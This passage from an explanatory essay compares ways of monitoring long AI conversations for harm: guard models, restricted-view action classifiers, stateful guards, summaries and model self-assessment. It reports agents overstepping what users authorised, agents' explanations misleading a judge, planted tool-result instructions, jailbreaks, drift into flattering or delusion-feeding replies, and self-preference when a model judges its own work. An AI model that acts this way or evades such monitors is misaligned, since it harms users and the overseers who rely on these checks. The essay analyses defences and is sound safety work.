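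Adler suggests that companies gently push users to end very long sessions and start new ones, which matches the reasoning behind the fresh reader. If accumulated context causes the drift, a new session removes the cause. The operator could use a count of flags to decide when to suggest one.

### The flags in the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI may never have run the detector in the Brooks case, but Adam Raine's parents allege that it ran the whole time in their son's. Adam, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 with a confidence above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent.

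If these figures are right, the number of alarms would have varied sixteenfold with the choice of threshold, but even the strictest of the three thresholds would have raised 23. The figures are weaker evidence about output review. *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, by the public defender Eliza Orlins, describes the flagged messages as Adam's own. If so, the system was reviewing inputs, and its flags show that it recognised a user in danger, but not whether it would have recognised an unsafe reply.

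The dispute is mainly about what OpenAI did with the flags. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents argue that the company could have stopped the conversations or sent them to human reviewers, and that it already uses such technology to block requests for copyrighted material. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the parents want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide or self-harm.

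OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use and that the complaint quotes selectively from his chats, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The court has sealed the logs, so outsiders can't check either account. Before this filing, the parents had amended their complaint from reckless indifference to the more serious charge of intentional misconduct, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) still lists the case among the suits against OpenAI and gives no ruling or trial date.

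Even if both sides' numbers are correct, the 100 referrals came from the primary model, and by OpenAI's own account its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. If ordinary code intervenes after a flag, the intervention doesn't depend on the primary model's state. That independence is a large part of the reason for having a separate guard, and an operator loses it by leaving the response to the model under review.

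Choosing the right intervention is harder. Cutting off a suicidal teenager mid-conversation could do harm, and passing the chat to a stranger compromises their privacy. In August 2025, OpenAI said it responded differently to different risks. It automatically blocked replies that its classifiers flagged as going against the model's training. It sent cases of users planning to hurt others to a small team of human reviewers, who could refer imminent threats to the police, but it did not refer self-harm cases. The company also admitted that it had failed to block some content, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

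### A reviewer with a restricted view

Anthropic has deployed a reviewer that sees more than a single output but less than the full transcript, and it connects each flag to an action. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped paying attention. Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, a classifier running on another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, that checks risky actions before they run. Claude Code can still read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without the classifier's approval.

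The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes everything else, including the agent's own explanations and the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions from an attacker. (A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them.)

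This restricts what the classifier sees by source, not by length. It still sees earlier tool calls and the user's requests, so it can connect a script with the later command that runs it and compare an action with what the user asked for.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier more context and less. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user authorised. Showing it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. This is close to a direct test of the fresh-reader argument, but unfortunately the post gives no figures for either alternative. The limited evidence supports the argument on missed detections, but with more false alarms.

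The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again and writes out its reasoning before it decides.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
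| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent is about nine cases out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic doesn't break the rates down by session length, so we can't tell from them whether the classifier does worse late in a long session.

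In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The misleading request was part of the context that the designers had deliberately kept, because without that context the classifier couldn't tell a requested deletion from an unrequested one.

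The restricted view is also weak when the agent hands work to a second agent. In the second agent's session, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never asked for looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the handover, while the instruction is still recognisable as the first agent's own.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, the program ends the process. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry, and the running total helps protect against an agent that keeps trying to reach the same forbidden result.

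Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026. By then users were approving 97 percent of manual requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claims that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested. The earlier engineering post had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action.

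## The case for reviewing the whole conversation

A guard model that reads only "Yes, go tonight" can't determine whether the advice is dangerous or harmless. Some replies are harmful only because of the turns before them, so a guard that doesn't see those turns can't detect the harm, however accurate it is.

Adding a few recent turns helps only if they include the one that matters, and the operator can't know in advance which one that will be. *Synthius-Mem* (2026), a paper on chatbot memory, points out that a 20-message window leaves out 96 percent of a 500-message conversation. The full history can also show where a conversation is heading. *THRD* (2026), which describes a defence against users who work towards a forbidden answer step by step, argues that one partly helpful reply is rarely a violation by itself but does signal that the conversation is moving towards harm.

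Earlier turns can also show that a reply is harmless. A guard model that reviews only the latest reply could flag a violent scene as harmful, even if the user explained 50 turns ago that it belongs to a play. Anthropic's Claude Code classifier made this kind of mistake when it was given only the agent's tool calls.

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) tested a classifier on replies that are unsafe only in context, with and without that context, and concluded that the context was the key information. Context helped less with unqualified medical advice, probably because a classifier can recognise such advice from medical words in the reply itself. The dataset contained only context-dependent cases, so the result shows that a classifier can use context but doesn't show how often it needs to.

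### Reading the reply together with the request

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect Claude against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The older version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Some harmful replies got through because the second classifier checked them without the prompt, and they looked harmless on their own.

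In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier". It judges the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as Claude writes, each time in the context of the conversation so far.

The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1 percent of a set of real chats. Human testers then looked for methods of getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk failure if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older system had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate.

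With so few failures, luck could explain the difference. If the two systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about one time in four. A later version that also judges exchanges had five failures in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate, which makes luck less likely. But the exchange classifier also used a larger model to check replies than the older system did, so part of the gain may come from the larger model. The testers were deliberately attacking the system, so the results don't show how it handles a model whose behaviour drifts over hundreds of friendly turns.

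### Giving the guard the full transcript

The simplest way to give a guard the history is to include all of it in every call. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) built such a guard for chatbots that offer mental health support. At each turn, the guard receives the whole conversation so far and labels only the latest user message as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others.

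Real crises are rare, so Farinhas and colleagues wrote about 300 scenarios and had one language model play the patient and another the therapist. A judge model then labelled each user message after reading all the user's messages, including later ones. The labels could therefore reflect how a risk developed, although the finished guard does not see later messages. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3Guard on 5,812 labelled messages.

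For the test set, ten clinical psychologists played patients in conversations with a therapy model, and three others labelled the messages. The table compares the guards on these conversations. AUROC is the probability that a guard scores a random unsafe message above a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect guard scores 1. The last two columns count the guards' own safe and unsafe labels, without an adjusted threshold.

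| Guard model | AUROC | False-positive rate at 90% recall | Unsafe messages flagged (of 42) | Safe messages flagged (of 1,092) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 37 | 32 |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 36 | 40 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 21 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 30 | 17 |

At 90 percent recall, about half of the larger MindGuard's flags would be correct, compared with about a third of Llama Guard's. But the 42 unsafe messages come from only 17 conversations, and the small differences in AUROC could be due to chance.

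The comparison also can't show how much the earlier turns help, because the general-purpose guards received them too. MindGuard's advantage must come from something else, most likely its specialised training. Measuring the effect of the earlier turns would require running the same guard with and without them.

They also tested whether the flags improve a chatbot's behaviour. In 725 simulated conversations, a model playing a patient talked about ordinary stress and then, at a set turn, brought up a crisis. Each flag sent the chatbot an instruction to respond to the risk. With GLM-4.6 as the therapist chatbot, adding the smaller MindGuard reduced the share of crises without a proper safety response from 25.1 to 7.6 percent. The best general-purpose guard reduced it to about 14 percent. GLM-4.6 also labelled MindGuard's training data and judged this test, which may have favoured MindGuard.

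This design suits the case of the man who describes threats against his former partner and then asks whether to drive over. MindGuard could flag his question because it has his earlier messages. But it doesn't label the chatbot's replies, so it wouldn't flag them if they began to encourage him. The test conversations were also fairly short, averaging about 17 turns, and the researchers trained the guard on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that MindGuard may miss gradual patterns that develop over several sessions.

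### Keeping a running state

A stateful guard stores a record of fixed size and updates it after every turn, so the program doesn't have to supply the old text again. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe one from the company Highflame. It works in three steps:

1. A small language model turns the user's latest message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It gives more weight to words associated with known attacks.
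2. A recurrent network combines the embedding with the state stored after the previous turn. Each of the network's three layers has a state of 2,048 numbers.
3. A classifier reads the new state and the latest embedding and outputs the probability of an attack. It receives the embedding separately so that a calm history cannot hide an obvious attack in a single message.

The network updates each number in the state as follows:

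new state = (1 − *z*) × old state + *z* × candidate

The candidate is a proposed value based on the new message and the old state. The network recalculates *z*, which lies between 0 and 1, at each turn. If the old state is 0.2, the candidate is 0.8 and *z* is 0.25, the new state is 0.35.

The formula also shows how such a guard can lose information from early messages. If *z* stayed at 0.05, the direct contribution of one early message would shrink to less than 1 percent after 100 turns. The network can learn to keep *z* near zero when nothing important happens, but only if a long memory helps on the training conversations.

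Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 jailbreak conversations and 800 harmless ones. It reached an F1 score of 0.84, with a recall of 83 percent and a precision of 86 percent. These figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5 percent of the harmless conversations. The next-best guards, Llama Prompt Guard 2 and IBM's Granite Guardian, both had an F1 score of 0.67. DeepContext took 4.2 turns on average to flag the attacks it caught.

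DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 64 for Qwen3Guard, but the paper gives both 125 and 1,430 milliseconds for Granite Guardian, so its speed comparisons need some caution. The accuracy comparison somewhat favours DeepContext, because a third of the attack conversations and a quarter of the harmless ones came from collections that also supplied training data, although the test used different samples. The attacks had a median length of 7 turns and a maximum of 49, so the test provides little evidence about memory over 300 messages.

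Another result from the same test fits poorly with the view that a guard should read everything. The researchers ran three guard models and one general-purpose model, GPT-5 nano, once with the whole conversation and once with only the last five turns.

| Guard model | F1, whole conversation | F1, last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
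| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.42 | 0.51 |

None did better with the full text. Albrethsen and colleagues suspect that dilution is the cause, which *LongGuard* (2026) distinguishes from the effect of length itself. The material that changed the primary model's behaviour may also sway a guard that reads everything. A guard needs the earlier turns to detect some harms, but having them doesn't ensure that it will use them well.

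An operator can also review more than the latest message but less than the whole history. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a scanner that scores a sliding window of user messages at every turn and takes the highest score as the score for the conversation. The window can range from a single message to the full history. Taking the highest score makes false alarms more likely in long sessions, because every additional window is another chance for one.

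DeepContext encodes the user's messages, so its state tracks what the user is trying to do. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a state more relevant to context drift, which tracks how far the conversation has moved in meaning, what has been disclosed, and whether the model's refusals are softening. It also measures how long the guard takes to detect a problem, which recall doesn't measure.

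### Passing on short notes

A third option is to summarise the important history in a few sentences. For the man with the court order, the summary might record that he has found his former partner's new address and said she will regret leaving. In about 30 tokens, this would give a guard the context it needs to judge "Yes, go tonight".

OpenAI uses such notes in ChatGPT, but to carry warnings from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these safety summaries when it detects signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how much earlier context to consider.

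In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. OpenAI doesn't say who or what gave the scores, and it gives no baseline, such as the score of an ordinary summary. Some summaries could also contain serious mistakes despite the 4.34 average. At the extreme, five out of six could be perfect and the sixth completely wrong. A wrong summary may leave a user under suspicion for something they never said.

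OpenAI credits the improvements it reported in long single conversations to its May 2026 updates as a whole, which also included new policies and training. In tests across several conversations, where the summaries matter most, OpenAI reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52 percent for harm to others and 39 percent for suicide and self-harm, again without giving starting rates.

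These results support the claim that earlier context matters, but they don't test a guard model. The summaries inform ChatGPT's own reply, so their effect still depends on the primary model. An operator could give the same summaries to a separate guard model, but OpenAI's figures don't show how well that would work.

### The shape of a conversation

All the designs above look for risky content. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, examines whether the path of a conversation can give warning before any harmful content appears. Ozmen and Majumdar generated 7,525 automated jailbreak attempts of at most eight turns each against four models. They turned every message into a point in a space where similar messages lie close together, then measured the path between the points, including its length and when it made unusual jumps.

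Simple classifiers trained on these measurements could tell successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But most of this came from the number of turns. An attack ended as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the eight-turn limit. Ozmen and Majumdar estimated how much length contributed by assuming that the scores follow bell curves. In that model, the separation due to length and the separation due to shape combine like the sides of a right triangle:

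3.35² ≈ 3.27² + 0.74²

The total separation between successful and failed attacks is 3.35. The part due to length is 3.27 and the part due to shape is 0.74, so length accounts for about 95 percent of the squared total.

To remove the effect of length, the researchers kept 2,926 conversations and cut each to its first six turns. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They then removed more turns from the end and compared their best classifier with Llama Guard 4.

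| Turns kept | AUROC from shape | AUROC of Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.61 | not reported |

So some information about the outcome is present by the second turn. With four turns, Llama Guard is at chance, but it is designed to detect harmful content, and the early turns contain little of it. The early signal is also weak. An AUROC of 0.61 means it would rank a random successful attack above a random failed one only 61 percent of the time.

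Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results can't show whether shape separates attacks from ordinary use. A user who moves quickly from one subject to another might produce the same path as an attacker. Ozmen and Majumdar also used only one kind of attack, and they leave open whether the signal carries over to others.

Differences in conversation length can distort tests of whole-conversation review. In the DeepContext test, the attacks had a median of 7 turns, while the harmless conversations had a median of 4. A guard that just became more likely to flag a conversation with every turn would score better on such data than its ability to recognise attacks justifies. It would raise constant false alarms in a product where harmless sessions run to hundreds of messages.

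### The cost of reading everything

If the guard rereads the transcript after every reply, each call is longer than the last. Doubling the length of the 300-message conversation would roughly quadruple the total number of tokens the guard reads, from 4.6 million to 18 million.

Operators can avoid most of this, for example by checking each reply alone and rereading the whole conversation only after every tenth reply. In the 300-message example, this takes about 590,000 tokens, an eighth of what full review at every turn takes. Harm that depends on earlier turns might then go undetected for up to nine more replies, which may be acceptable when a user's delusion builds over weeks but not when an agent is about to delete files.

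Another option is to screen traffic with a smaller model and run the full review only on what it flags. Anthropic's exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the older pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which forwarded about 10 percent of traffic. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced compute by a factor of 5.4.

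The final version starts with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations Claude computes anyway as it writes, so it doesn't have to reread the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1 percent to the computation Claude Opus 4 requires and refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries during a month of use with Sonnet 4.5. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk failure. Because the probe relies on Claude's own activations, the guard is less separate from the model it reviews.

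### Who gets to see the conversation

A full-transcript guard processes everything a user has said, including the parts unrelated to safety. Supporters of this design can reply that the primary model already receives the same text. If the guard runs on the operator's own computers and keeps nothing, the additional exposure is small. That exposure grows when the operator stores transcripts for later review or when a flag sends a long private conversation to an employee. The reviewer may have to read most of a 200-turn conversation to understand a harm that developed over the course of it.

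With notes or a running state, the operator needs to keep less data. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that companies could monitor DeepContext's state instead of storing large text logs. But that state is a list of numbers, so a reviewer can't read it to learn why the guard raised a flag, and a user can't correct it. A written note is easier to check. However, a note from a conversation about suicidal thoughts can carry over into an unrelated one, which is why OpenAI limits how long it keeps its summaries and when it uses them. In the company's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

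### What a shorter record leaves out

A summary can omit details that matter later, because its writer often can't know which ones will. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs AI agents, gives examples of details such software can lose when it summarises a long chat. If a user approves something by clicking a button, the summary may drop the decision because the software records it as a tool result, not as something the user said. The software may also replace attachments with the word "image" in brackets. A guard that relied on such a summary could mistake an approved deletion for an unapproved one, or miss a threat the user had sent as a screenshot.

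In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) tested a stricter form of compression, which keeps the user's messages as a list and discards the assistant's replies. This cut the average conversation from about 3,200 tokens to 173. Kim trained three guards on full conversations and on compressed ones, then measured their recall on a set of multi-turn attacks.

| Guard model | Recall, full conversation | Recall, hyphenated list | Recall, numbered list |
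|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |
| Nemotron 8B | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |

Compression helped one guard in one format and hurt the other two in both. Qwen3Guard's recall fell by 60 points when numbers replaced the hyphens, although the user's messages were the same, so the results for each guard depend heavily on formatting. These recall figures also come without false-positive rates. The larger problem for context drift is that nearly all the discarded text was the assistant's, where a change in the primary model's behaviour would appear.

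One reply to this objection is to keep the original text and search it when needed. *CALMem* (2026) notes that summarisation "loses detail by design" and describes a chatbot memory system with a search step that recovers specific passages. A guard could read a short summary, then retrieve the turn where the man mentioned the court order. This works when something in the latest exchange suggests what to look for. For example, "Should I drive over tonight?" might lead a search to earlier messages about the former partner.

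Search helps less with a trend, such as the steadily warmer praise for the user's novel, because no single earlier turn reveals it. The operator could instead store a measurement from each reply. For example, a count of the problems the model named in each chapter would be four at turn 5, one at turn 40 and none at turn 80. That decline would be reason enough to question the praise, but the operator would have the counts only if it had decided at the start to record them.

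## The case for letting the model assess its own conversation

Rereading a long conversation takes a lot of compute and summarising it loses details, but the primary model already has the whole conversation in its context. An operator can therefore ask the primary model for a safety verdict after each reply. Anthropic has done this with Claude since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes the method and relates it to earlier work on language models that monitor their own behaviour.

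After each of Claude's replies, the program adds a short instruction, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude responds with a brief assessment of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is at stake, how high a priority the case is for human review, and whether Claude refused. It explains its verdict in one sentence. Users don't see these assessments, according to Business Today.

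Zhang and colleagues argue that self-assessment takes little extra compute, because Claude has just processed the conversation, and that it improves with every new model, because the model that had the conversation also assesses it. A separate guard model improves only when its developer retrains it. If the primary model improves and the guard doesn't, the guard may no longer be able to assess the primary model's work well.

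### Reusing stored computation

The low cost depends on the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that a language model builds up as it processes text. K and V stand for keys and values. For each token, every layer of the network computes a key and a value, both of which are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the network compares a third list, the query, with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight *w* that its token receives. The network then adds up the values *v* in proportion to these weights:

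result = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

In the standard design, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding text at the end doesn't change them. The program can therefore cache them instead of recomputing them. When it adds the safety instruction, the conversation is already cached, so Claude has to process only the instruction and its own short answer.

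In the 300-message conversation from earlier, a guard model that reread everything after each reply would read about 4.6 million tokens. If the safety instruction took 20 tokens and the assessment 10, self-assessment would add only 30 tokens for each of the 150 replies, or 4,500 in total. But the primary model is much larger than the guard. If it needed 100 times as much computation per token, self-assessment would take as much computation as running the guard on 450,000 tokens, which is a tenth of what full rereading would take but four times what checking each reply alone would take.

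A separate guard can also keep a cache. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions in sessions that often reach 100,000 tokens. The system returns its earlier verdict when a request is repeated, and in other cases it can evaluate only the text added since the last check. A small guard that processed each message of the 300-message conversation once would read about 65,000 tokens, which is cheaper than self-assessment under the same assumptions. Self-assessment therefore saves the most over a separate reviewer as large as Claude, which would have to process the entire conversation itself.

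Press articles in Prothom Alo (*অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*) and ABP Live (in Hindi) report that each check uses ten extra tokens and that self-assessment increases computing costs by less than 2 percent. They compare this with about 24 percent for Anthropic's earlier safeguards and up to 16 percent for OpenAI's. Ten tokens are hardly enough for a full assessment with a one-sentence explanation, so the figure probably describes harmless conversations, where Claude has little to report. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's newest separate classifiers, which add only about 1 percent but look for a much narrower set of harms.

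### What Anthropic found

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, both at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A prompted classifier is a general-purpose language model that labels text by following written instructions, without special training for the task. The percentages therefore measure agreement with another model, which can itself be wrong.

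Business Today reports that self-assessment runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic worldwide, so even a low false-positive rate could produce more flags than people can read. A 1 percent rate, for example, means about 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. The priority score helps because human reviewers can start with the most serious cases.

According to Prothom Alo, Anthropic's researchers also removed certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from the training data, and Claude still detected 90 percent of these threats. ABP Live gives the figure as "up to" 90 percent and credits Claude's general knowledge. This is an advantage over a guard model with a fixed list of categories, which may have no label for a new kind of harm. But Claude must have read a great deal about fraud and cyberattacks before Anthropic trained it to assess conversations, so a harm that people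 have barely written about would be a harder test.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. They also used it to improve the company's other classifiers. Both press accounts report that in August alone it flagged more than 100,000 cases involving child sexual abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. This suggests that assessments of individual conversations can be combined to show what one customer is doing across many of them.

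None of these results is specific to long conversations. The 78 and 94 percent are overall rates, which can hide a complete failure in a small group. Suppose a long context has changed Claude's behaviour in 5 of every 100 high-priority conversations, and self-assessment misses all five. It could still reach 94 percent by catching 94 of the other 95. To check, Anthropic would need to compare detection rates across conversations of different lengths, and ideally between those in which Claude's behaviour had drifted and those in which it hadn't.

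### Harmful requests and harmful replies

Anthropic designed self-assessment to detect misuse, which is only part of the problem of context drift. A user might ask for a phishing email at turn 2 and again at turn 140. Both requests are harmful, so Claude can flag the conversation whether it refuses or complies, without having to conclude that its own reply was wrong.

Similarly, when the man who threatened his former partner asks whether to drive over that night, Claude has the court order and the threats in its context, even if he mentioned them 100 turns earlier. Nobody has to choose a review window or write a summary in advance.

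The novelist who shares chapters with the model makes no harmful request. The harm comes from the model, whose praise gets warmer although the writing doesn't improve. A model told to look for potentially harmful requests would be unlikely to flag this conversation or Allan Brooks's. An operator could instead ask it, for example, whether the assistant's standards have slipped since the first chapter. The model has both the early and the late replies in its context, so it could compare them. But it would have to find fault with its own conduct, and the result would depend on how readily it does that.

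### The same weights and the same context

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method relies on a model to report itself just after answering. He writes that small moderation models reason less well but are at least isolated from whatever persuaded the primary model to cooperate. Once a prompt has got past the primary model's safety training, self-assessment works only if reflecting afterwards frees the model from the attacker's framing, which O'Shei calls a "circular dependency".

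The objection also applies to drift without an attacker. If an operator had asked Qwen for a safety verdict after it called its simulated user a pioneer, Qwen would have answered with all the messages that led it to that view still in its context. A model that sincerely treats the user as a pioneer may not flag a problem.

The position of the instruction could add to the problem. Many guard models receive their policy first, so they process the conversation with the policy already in context. In self-assessment the instruction comes last, after Claude has computed the keys and values for the conversation, and these can't change in response to it. Claude can still attend to any earlier passage when it writes the assessment, but it has to use representations it formed during a different task. Putting the instruction first would solve this, but the program could then no longer reuse the cache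 from the ordinary conversation.

Anthropic's Claude Code takes nearly the opposite approach. It hides the agent's explanations and the tool results from its classifier, another Claude model, whereas a model assessing its own conversation sees both. The classifier missed more overeager actions when Anthropic put both back. This is the closest evidence that an agent's own words can mislead a judge from the same model family, though Anthropic published no figures and restored the explanations and tool results together.

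### Do models favour their own work?

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they serve as judges. If this bias carries over to safety judgements, Claude might excuse a reply that it would flag in another model's conversation.

Self-preference bias is hard to measure. A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that ordinary win rates can't separate the two. Hard questions add another difficulty, because a model that gets one wrong may also fail to recognise the wrong answer when it acts as judge, whoever wrote it.

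*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a baseline to correct for this. It compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If the rates were 60 and 52 percent, only the 8-point difference would count as self-preference, and the rest would be ordinary error on a hard question. In self-assessment, ordinary errors also matter, because Claude can miss a harm without any favouritism if it doesn't understand that the reply is dangerous. A different model of similar ability might miss the same harm.

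The bias also appears when judges check an output against a list of criteria, which is closer to applying a safety policy than choosing the better of two answers is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures it with a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours its own outputs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own, and the bias was weaker for outputs it didn't recognise. Familiar wording doesn't fully explain the bias, because among the outputs whose wording the judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, though only 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of health questions.

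On both benchmarks, self-preference also grew with output length, possibly because longer outputs are harder to evaluate. This is weak evidence that a model would be more biased when reviewing its own long sessions, since the study varied the length of single answers and not of conversations.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of authorship from the effect of style. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had picked from a shared pool, so there was no writing style to recognise. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they didn't favour their own, and they scored their own slightly lower once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. But the judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own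 and lower when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of who had really made it.

Self-assessment resembles the labelled condition. The chat format marks every earlier reply as the assistant's, and the model that reads the safety instruction is that assistant. A fresh copy of Claude with identical weights might judge the same conversation more harshly if it were presented as a transcript of some other assistant. That could mean more correct flags, more false alarms or both. The operator would also lose the saving from the cache, because the fresh copy would have to process the transcript from the beginning.

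Rating story constraints is very different from reporting a dangerous reply. Chae and colleagues measured leniency with scores, and a slightly lenient judge could still flag a bomb recipe every time. Leniency would matter more in borderline cases, where gradual drift tends to produce its early mistakes.

Anthropic could test the objection by having the same Claude model assess unsafe replies from late in long conversations under three conditions: in the original conversation, in a transcript attributed to another assistant, and on their own. If Claude flagged many more replies in the transcript than in the original conversation, the likely cause would be that the original presents the replies as Claude's own. If Claude missed them in both but flagged them when it read them alone, the accumulated context would be the more likely cause.

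### Judging is a different task from answering

A defender of self-assessment can reply that whatever led the model to write a bad answer won't necessarily make it misjudge the conversation. Someone who persuades Claude to play a criminal in a story has changed what Claude writes next. But the safety instruction is to describe what has happened in the conversation, and a model can describe a role accurately while playing it.

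Research on drift gives this reply some support. In the experiments on the Assistant Axis, the latest message affected the next reply much more than earlier drift did. In self-assessment, the latest message is the safety instruction, which might bring the model back towards its normal behaviour. Reminders of the original goal also reduced drift in simulated customer conversations. But telling models to check their earlier answers in a long chain of sums did not fully stop old mistakes from causing new ones. None of these experiments involved asking a model for a safety verdict.

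The high agreement on Claude Fable 5 also shows that the model often reports harmful conversations. But Claude may have already refused in some of these, since the assessment covers refusals too. A model that has just refused to write malware has already recognised the problem, so its flag is weak evidence that it would recognise harm while complying. Conversations in which Claude complied with a harmful request and then flagged it are stronger evidence, but the overall 78 percent figure doesn't separate them from refusals.

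The other main reply is that Anthropic doesn't rely on self-assessment alone, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an additional layer of defence. Anthropic also runs separate classifiers that check exchanges as they happen, and these may still flag a reply that Claude wrongly excuses. Human review adds a further check, as in the safety tests described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, where the company's models grade Claude's responses and people check the grading. O'Shei expects operators to use both self-checks, for subtle misuse over many turns, and fixed controls "that the model cannot talk itself out of."

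Self-assessment can be useful as one layer among several, even if it shares some of Claude's blind spots, because it only needs to catch cases that the other layers miss. It flags conversations for later review but does not block anything, and Anthropic may keep the flagged conversations for investigation under its existing data policies. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users try to get around it.

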